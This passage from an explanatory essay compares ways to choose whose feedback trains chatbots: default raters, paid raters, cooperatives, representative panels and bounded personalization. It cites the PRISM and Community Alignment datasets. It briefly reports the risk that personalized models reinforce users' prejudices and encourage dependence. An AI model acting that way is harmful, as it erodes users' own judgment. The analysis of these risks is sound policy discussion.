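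When the team asked one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The team then trained models toward particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely differed from the originals. An AI judge preferred models trained on the diverse sets to the originals about 70–90% of the time. This tests whether a model can learn a given set of values, but doesn't settle which values it should learn.

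Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see where people agree and disagree.

### Five arrangements compared

No developer has publicly tested today's default against payment, a cooperative, a representative panel and personalization. The studies above measured how results change with the choice of raters and answers. The table and much of the discussion below are predictions of what would happen if a company adopted each arrangement.

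| Arrangement | Who is counted | Who is missing | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's default | People who react, more heavily if they react often | Silent users, most business customers and people who don't use the product | The developer |
| Individual payment | People who find the price worthwhile | People who value their time or privacy more highly | The developer, which also sets the price |
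| Cooperative | Members, under their own voting rule | Everyone else | Members can withhold the data, and the developer can give it little weight |
| Representative panel | A sample of the public, each person equally | Groups too small or too hard to reach | The developer, unless it has agreed to be bound |
| Personalization within limits | Each user, for their own answers | Other people whom those answers affect | Lawmakers and the developer |

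Under today's default, only a few users rate answers, and it isn't clear whose values gain influence as a result. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited their participants, so they don't show which groups rate answers in ChatGPT or Claude. A developer could find out by surveying a sample of the users who rate answers and comparing them with those who don't.

**Individual payment.** Paying per rating would probably shift influence toward people for whom a small sum matters, as in the example where Z wins. This could be an improvement, though an accidental one, if poorer users are currently underrepresented. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also warns that workers may misreport their preferences to increase their pay or influence.

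Companies can design payments that encourage honesty even when there is no correct answer to check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions several such methods. The simplest pays raters when they agree with one another, but it would reveal little about minority views, because someone with an unusual opinion would earn more by guessing what the majority thinks. More sophisticated methods reward answers that turn out to be more common than people expected, but they require more than a click from raters.

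**A cooperative** lets members separate their influence from how often they give feedback. If all 100 users belonged to one and had one vote each, Y would win a Borda count however often the 51 rated answers. The members could also choose a different rule, which no other arrangement in the table lets contributors do. However, a cooperative could organize strategic answers far more easily than scattered users could, for example by telling 30 members to rank Y last. And if only translators or lawyers joined, the model would learn what suits them, which may not suit their clients.

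**A representative panel** has the best evidence behind it. In PRISM, large representative samples mostly chose better models for the population than small samples or samples of one group did. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or less than £16,000 for all 1,500 people, so a company could afford to repeat this for every major release.

Panels have two weaknesses. Panelists may judge requests they would never make, although Community Alignment partly addressed this by having annotators write some of the requests themselves. Equal representation also doesn't guarantee equal results, because a representative panel of the 100 users would still have 51 members who like X best. To protect the other 49, the developer would need a suitable aggregation rule as well as a fair sample.

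**Personalization within limits.** If the chatbot can answer different people differently, all 100 users can have their first choice. Personalization could also use feedback that would mislead a shared model, such as the request for a vegan recipe that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. According to Halpern and colleagues, current methods can estimate a user's preferences from a handful of choices by comparing them with patterns in other users.

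In their 2023 paper on personalization, Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies would add their own, and users would decide the rest. They propose limits because a model that adapts to each user could reinforce their prejudices, encourage dependence and make it harder for people with different views to understand one another. These predictions are based partly on experience with social media, and they look more plausible now that researchers have found that users approve of conversations in which they surrender their own judgment.

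Personalization can't settle what a chatbot should tell a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, because the answer affects applicants, who have no say in the manager's settings. Someone also has to decide the limits of personalization, and people disagree about those too. Personalization therefore leaves fewer questions to settle collectively, but the remaining ones are the most contested and still need a rule for aggregating people's views.
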